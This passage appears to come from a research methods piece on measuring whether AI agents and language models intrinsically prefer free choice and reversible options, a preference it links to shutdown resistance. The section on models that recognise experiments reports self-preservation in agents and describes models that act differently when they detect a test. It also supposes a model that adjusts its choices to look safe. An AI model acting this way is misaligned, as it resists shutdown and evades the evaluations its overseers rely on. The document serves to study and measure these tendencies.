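2. **Equal-payoff choice.** The agent visits both sides equally often, and the experimenter freezes its weights. It then picks a door, once per run. The marks are in random positions.
3. **Replayed control.** Before each choice, a copy of the agent goes through the free-choice door. The program marks the button that the copy pressed, so the forced-choice side lights the lamp that the agent would have lit itself. The meaningless mark has to appear in each position equally often as this one.
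4. **Rising price.** The experimenter varies *x* to find the price of choice, including negative values in case the agent dislikes choosing.
5. **Reversible route.** The agent picks between two passages with equal rewards, and can go back from only one of them. In one condition going back is useless, and in another it is worth 0.40.
6. **Removal of usefulness.** Groups of agents train in worlds where having a choice helps, does nothing or hurts. They then move to a world where it does nothing, and the experimenter tracks each group's price of choice until it stops changing.

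*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a good way to do the first step. A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. Similarly, Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same language model, which should not differ. Kaplan then trained copies of the model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, to see how much change the test could detect.

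To check a free-choice test, the experimenter can first put a free-choice panel behind both doors. The test should then measure no preference between them. The experimenter can also test planners like the one described earlier, giving them a bonus of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 for the one bit of empowerment on the free-choice side. The test should recover those four values. *SysAdmin* had only the equivalent of one planner with a very large bonus.

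The test needs a separate calibration for language models. Besides telling some copies that each choice is worth a certain number of points, the experimenter could train others on records of players who gave up known amounts for the chance to choose. The experimenter should test both kinds of copy with and without written reasoning. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. Without reasoning, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

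With random marking, an agent's favourite lamp is lit only half the time on the forced-choice side, so the agent may prefer the free-choice side just to get that lamp. The difference between the second and third steps shows how much of the preference comes from this. The experimenter should therefore measure how much an agent will give up for free choice under both kinds of marking.

An agent could also pass the first four steps and show no preference for the reversible route. It would then prefer to make selections but have no preference for keeping its options open, and the second preference is the one that matters for shutdown. The opposite result is also possible, so researchers should report separately how much the agent gives up for each.

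For a large language model, the histories in the sixth step may have to be given as records in the prompt, and these can't test habits from its original training. The apparatus also can't detect a preference for choosing between buttons even when the choice has no effect, because the agent can press either button on both sides. Leaving only one button on the forced-choice side would reveal this preference, but would bring back the errors that two buttons prevent.

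### Rival explanations

Each row of the table gives a way to test one alternative to intrinsic valuation.

| Rival explanation | Manipulation | If the agent values choice or options for themselves | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of the doors between runs | Preference stays with the free-choice door | Preference stays with the position |
| Wording | Replace "choose" and similar words with meaningless names, and let the agent learn from trials | Price stays about the same | Preference disappears |
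| Copied findings | Say in some runs that earlier subjects liked choosing, and in others that they disliked it | Price is similar in both | Preference follows the stated finding |
| Noise | Use one button on the forced-choice side, and compare variable with fixed rewards | Price is similar in both | Agent gives up reward only when rewards vary |
| Entropy bonus | Compare one button on the forced-choice side with two | Preference remains with two | Preference disappears with two |
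| Information | Tell the agent how many trials remain | Price is the same on the last trial | Price falls to zero by the last trial |
| Learned caution | Offer a route that only the agent can undo, before the user returns, and one that nobody can | Agent takes the route it can undo | Little or no preference |
| Training history | Compare agents for which choice used to help, do nothing or hurt, in a world where it slightly lowers reward | All groups settle at a similar price above zero | Groups differ at first, then stop giving up reward |

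Real results will often fall between the last two columns. If the amount a model gives up to choose drops from 0.08 to 0.05 when the doors get meaningless names, the wording probably accounts for about 0.03 of the original amount, and the other 0.05 still needs an explanation. The row for copied findings is the hardest to interpret, because a model that values choosing might still give up less after reading that others dislike it, just as people's tastes respond to other people's opinions.

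A change can also remove a preference by making the task harder to understand. After each change, the experimenter should check again that the agent chooses whichever door gives a much larger reward.

### How many runs

Suppose an experimenter does 200 runs of 100 trials each, and in every run the agent picks the same door all the way through. If it has no overall preference, the standard error of the share of runs that favour free choice is

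√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

A free-choice rate of 64%, like that of the people who chose between fractal images, would then be 0.14/0.035 = 4 standard errors from chance, which is strong evidence of a preference. Treating all 20,000 trials as independent would wrongly give 40 standard errors.

More generally, with *N* runs of *m* trials and a correlation of *ρ* between choices in the same run, the standard error is

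√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*m*)

where *p* is the overall share of free choices. For 200 runs and an even split, this gives:

| Correlation within a run | 1 trial per run | 100 trials per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.0035 |

GPT-4.1's choices between two equally good planets, described earlier, had a correlation of about 0.64 within a run. At that correlation, increasing the trials per run from 1 to 100 reduces the standard error only from 0.035 to 0.028, so the money is better spent on new runs.

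Runs can also use the same wording. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and treated each set of six as a single observation, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. If the 200 runs used only 20 different prompts, and the prompt fully determined the choice, the standard error would be 0.5/√20 = 0.11. The 64% preference would then be only 1.3 standard errors from chance. Writing 200 prompts and using each one once would be safer.

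An agent that splits its choices evenly over 200 runs could still have a preference as large as most pigeons', because the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% to 57%. Narrowing the interval to 2.5 percentage points either side would take about 1,500 runs. A report of no preference should therefore include how large a preference the test could have missed.

The estimate of how much reward an agent will give up to have a choice also has an error. If choices follow the rule given earlier with a temperature of 0.1, the share of free choices changes by 2.5 percentage points for each 0.01 of reward near the point of indifference. An error of 0.035 in the share therefore produces an error of 0.035/2.5 = 0.014 in the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.1 from zero, but not 0.01 from zero.

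Statistical significance doesn't identify the cause of a preference, either. The 64% result is four standard errors from chance, but maximization bias would lead two thirds of agents to prefer two levers over one, and the result is less than one standard error from that proportion. Only the manipulations in the earlier table can distinguish between such explanations.

### Models that recognise the experiment

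Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly picked test as more test-like than a randomly picked real session. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

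That measures what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted or act on it. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to a similar 2025 result, pointing out that a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently internally, so they distinguish the two to some degree even when nobody asks. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was in a test.

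It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment that showed a model can be trained to behave differently in tests, and a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that a scenario was an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues report that models that don't reason in writing mention a test less than 1% of the time, but don't clearly behave as though they were unaware of it.

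A model that recognizes a free-choice experiment could shift the result in either direction. It may reproduce the known human preference for having a choice, or it may take the experiment for a safety test and conclude that a safe model shouldn't seek options. If both happen, the effects could cancel out, leaving an average near zero that hides them.

The experimenter can test whether the stated purpose of the task affects the model's choices by varying it between runs. Some prompts would give no purpose, some would describe the task as a test of whether models like to choose, and others would describe it as a test of memory for colours. A preference for choice that appears only with the true description is probably a response to that description. Comparing these groups is better than asking the model whether it suspects a test, because the question could raise the suspicion.

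It would also help to build the choice into ordinary work, as in the experiment where monkeys could choose the order of their tasks. A list of jobs looks less like an experiment than two doors and a pair of lamps do. An agent with ten short jobs to do could either set the order itself or accept an order from the program. The program would use the order that an exact copy of the agent had just chosen for the same jobs.

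### Deciding the analysis in advance

Trying another prompt costs a few cents, so a researcher can easily keep trying until one gives an interesting result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) demonstrates this danger by running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

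Vaccaro recommends *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. In the proposed template, researchers report the exact model version, settings, full prompts, and rules for handling refusals and unusable answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Without that history, a researcher could try many versions and then register only the one that worked.

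Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that preregistration is pointless for such experiments. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, since it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the versions the researcher abandoned. Researchers can still explore if they label the work as exploratory.

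Kaplan dealt with the same problem by writing new questions. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan picked the two that had shown the clearest shifts, and all the reported results for those two came from questions written afterwards. Someone running a free-choice experiment could likewise develop the task with one set of prompts and test it with another.

For the protocol above, the registration should fix at least these points:

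- **Exclusions:** which comprehension checks an agent has to pass before anyone looks at its preferences.
- **Sample:** how many runs, prompts and trained agents there will be, and which of these count as independent.
- **Size:** the smallest price that counts as a preference, and the largest that still counts as none.
- **Models:** every model in the test, with a commitment to report them all. If 15 models have no preference, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 54%.
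- **Conclusion:** which pattern of results would count as intrinsic valuation.

A reasonable rule for the last point would require the agent to give up more reward for free choice than the registered minimum, in tests with replay, meaningless names and both door orders. The agent would also have to keep doing so after long experience of a world where choosing brings no benefit. If an agent prefers the free-choice door when both doors give equal reward but abandons it for the smallest extra reward, the experimenter should report a tie-breaking habit. If the agent stops giving up reward for free choice once choosing is no longer useful, the experimenter should report an instrumental strategy or a leftover from training.
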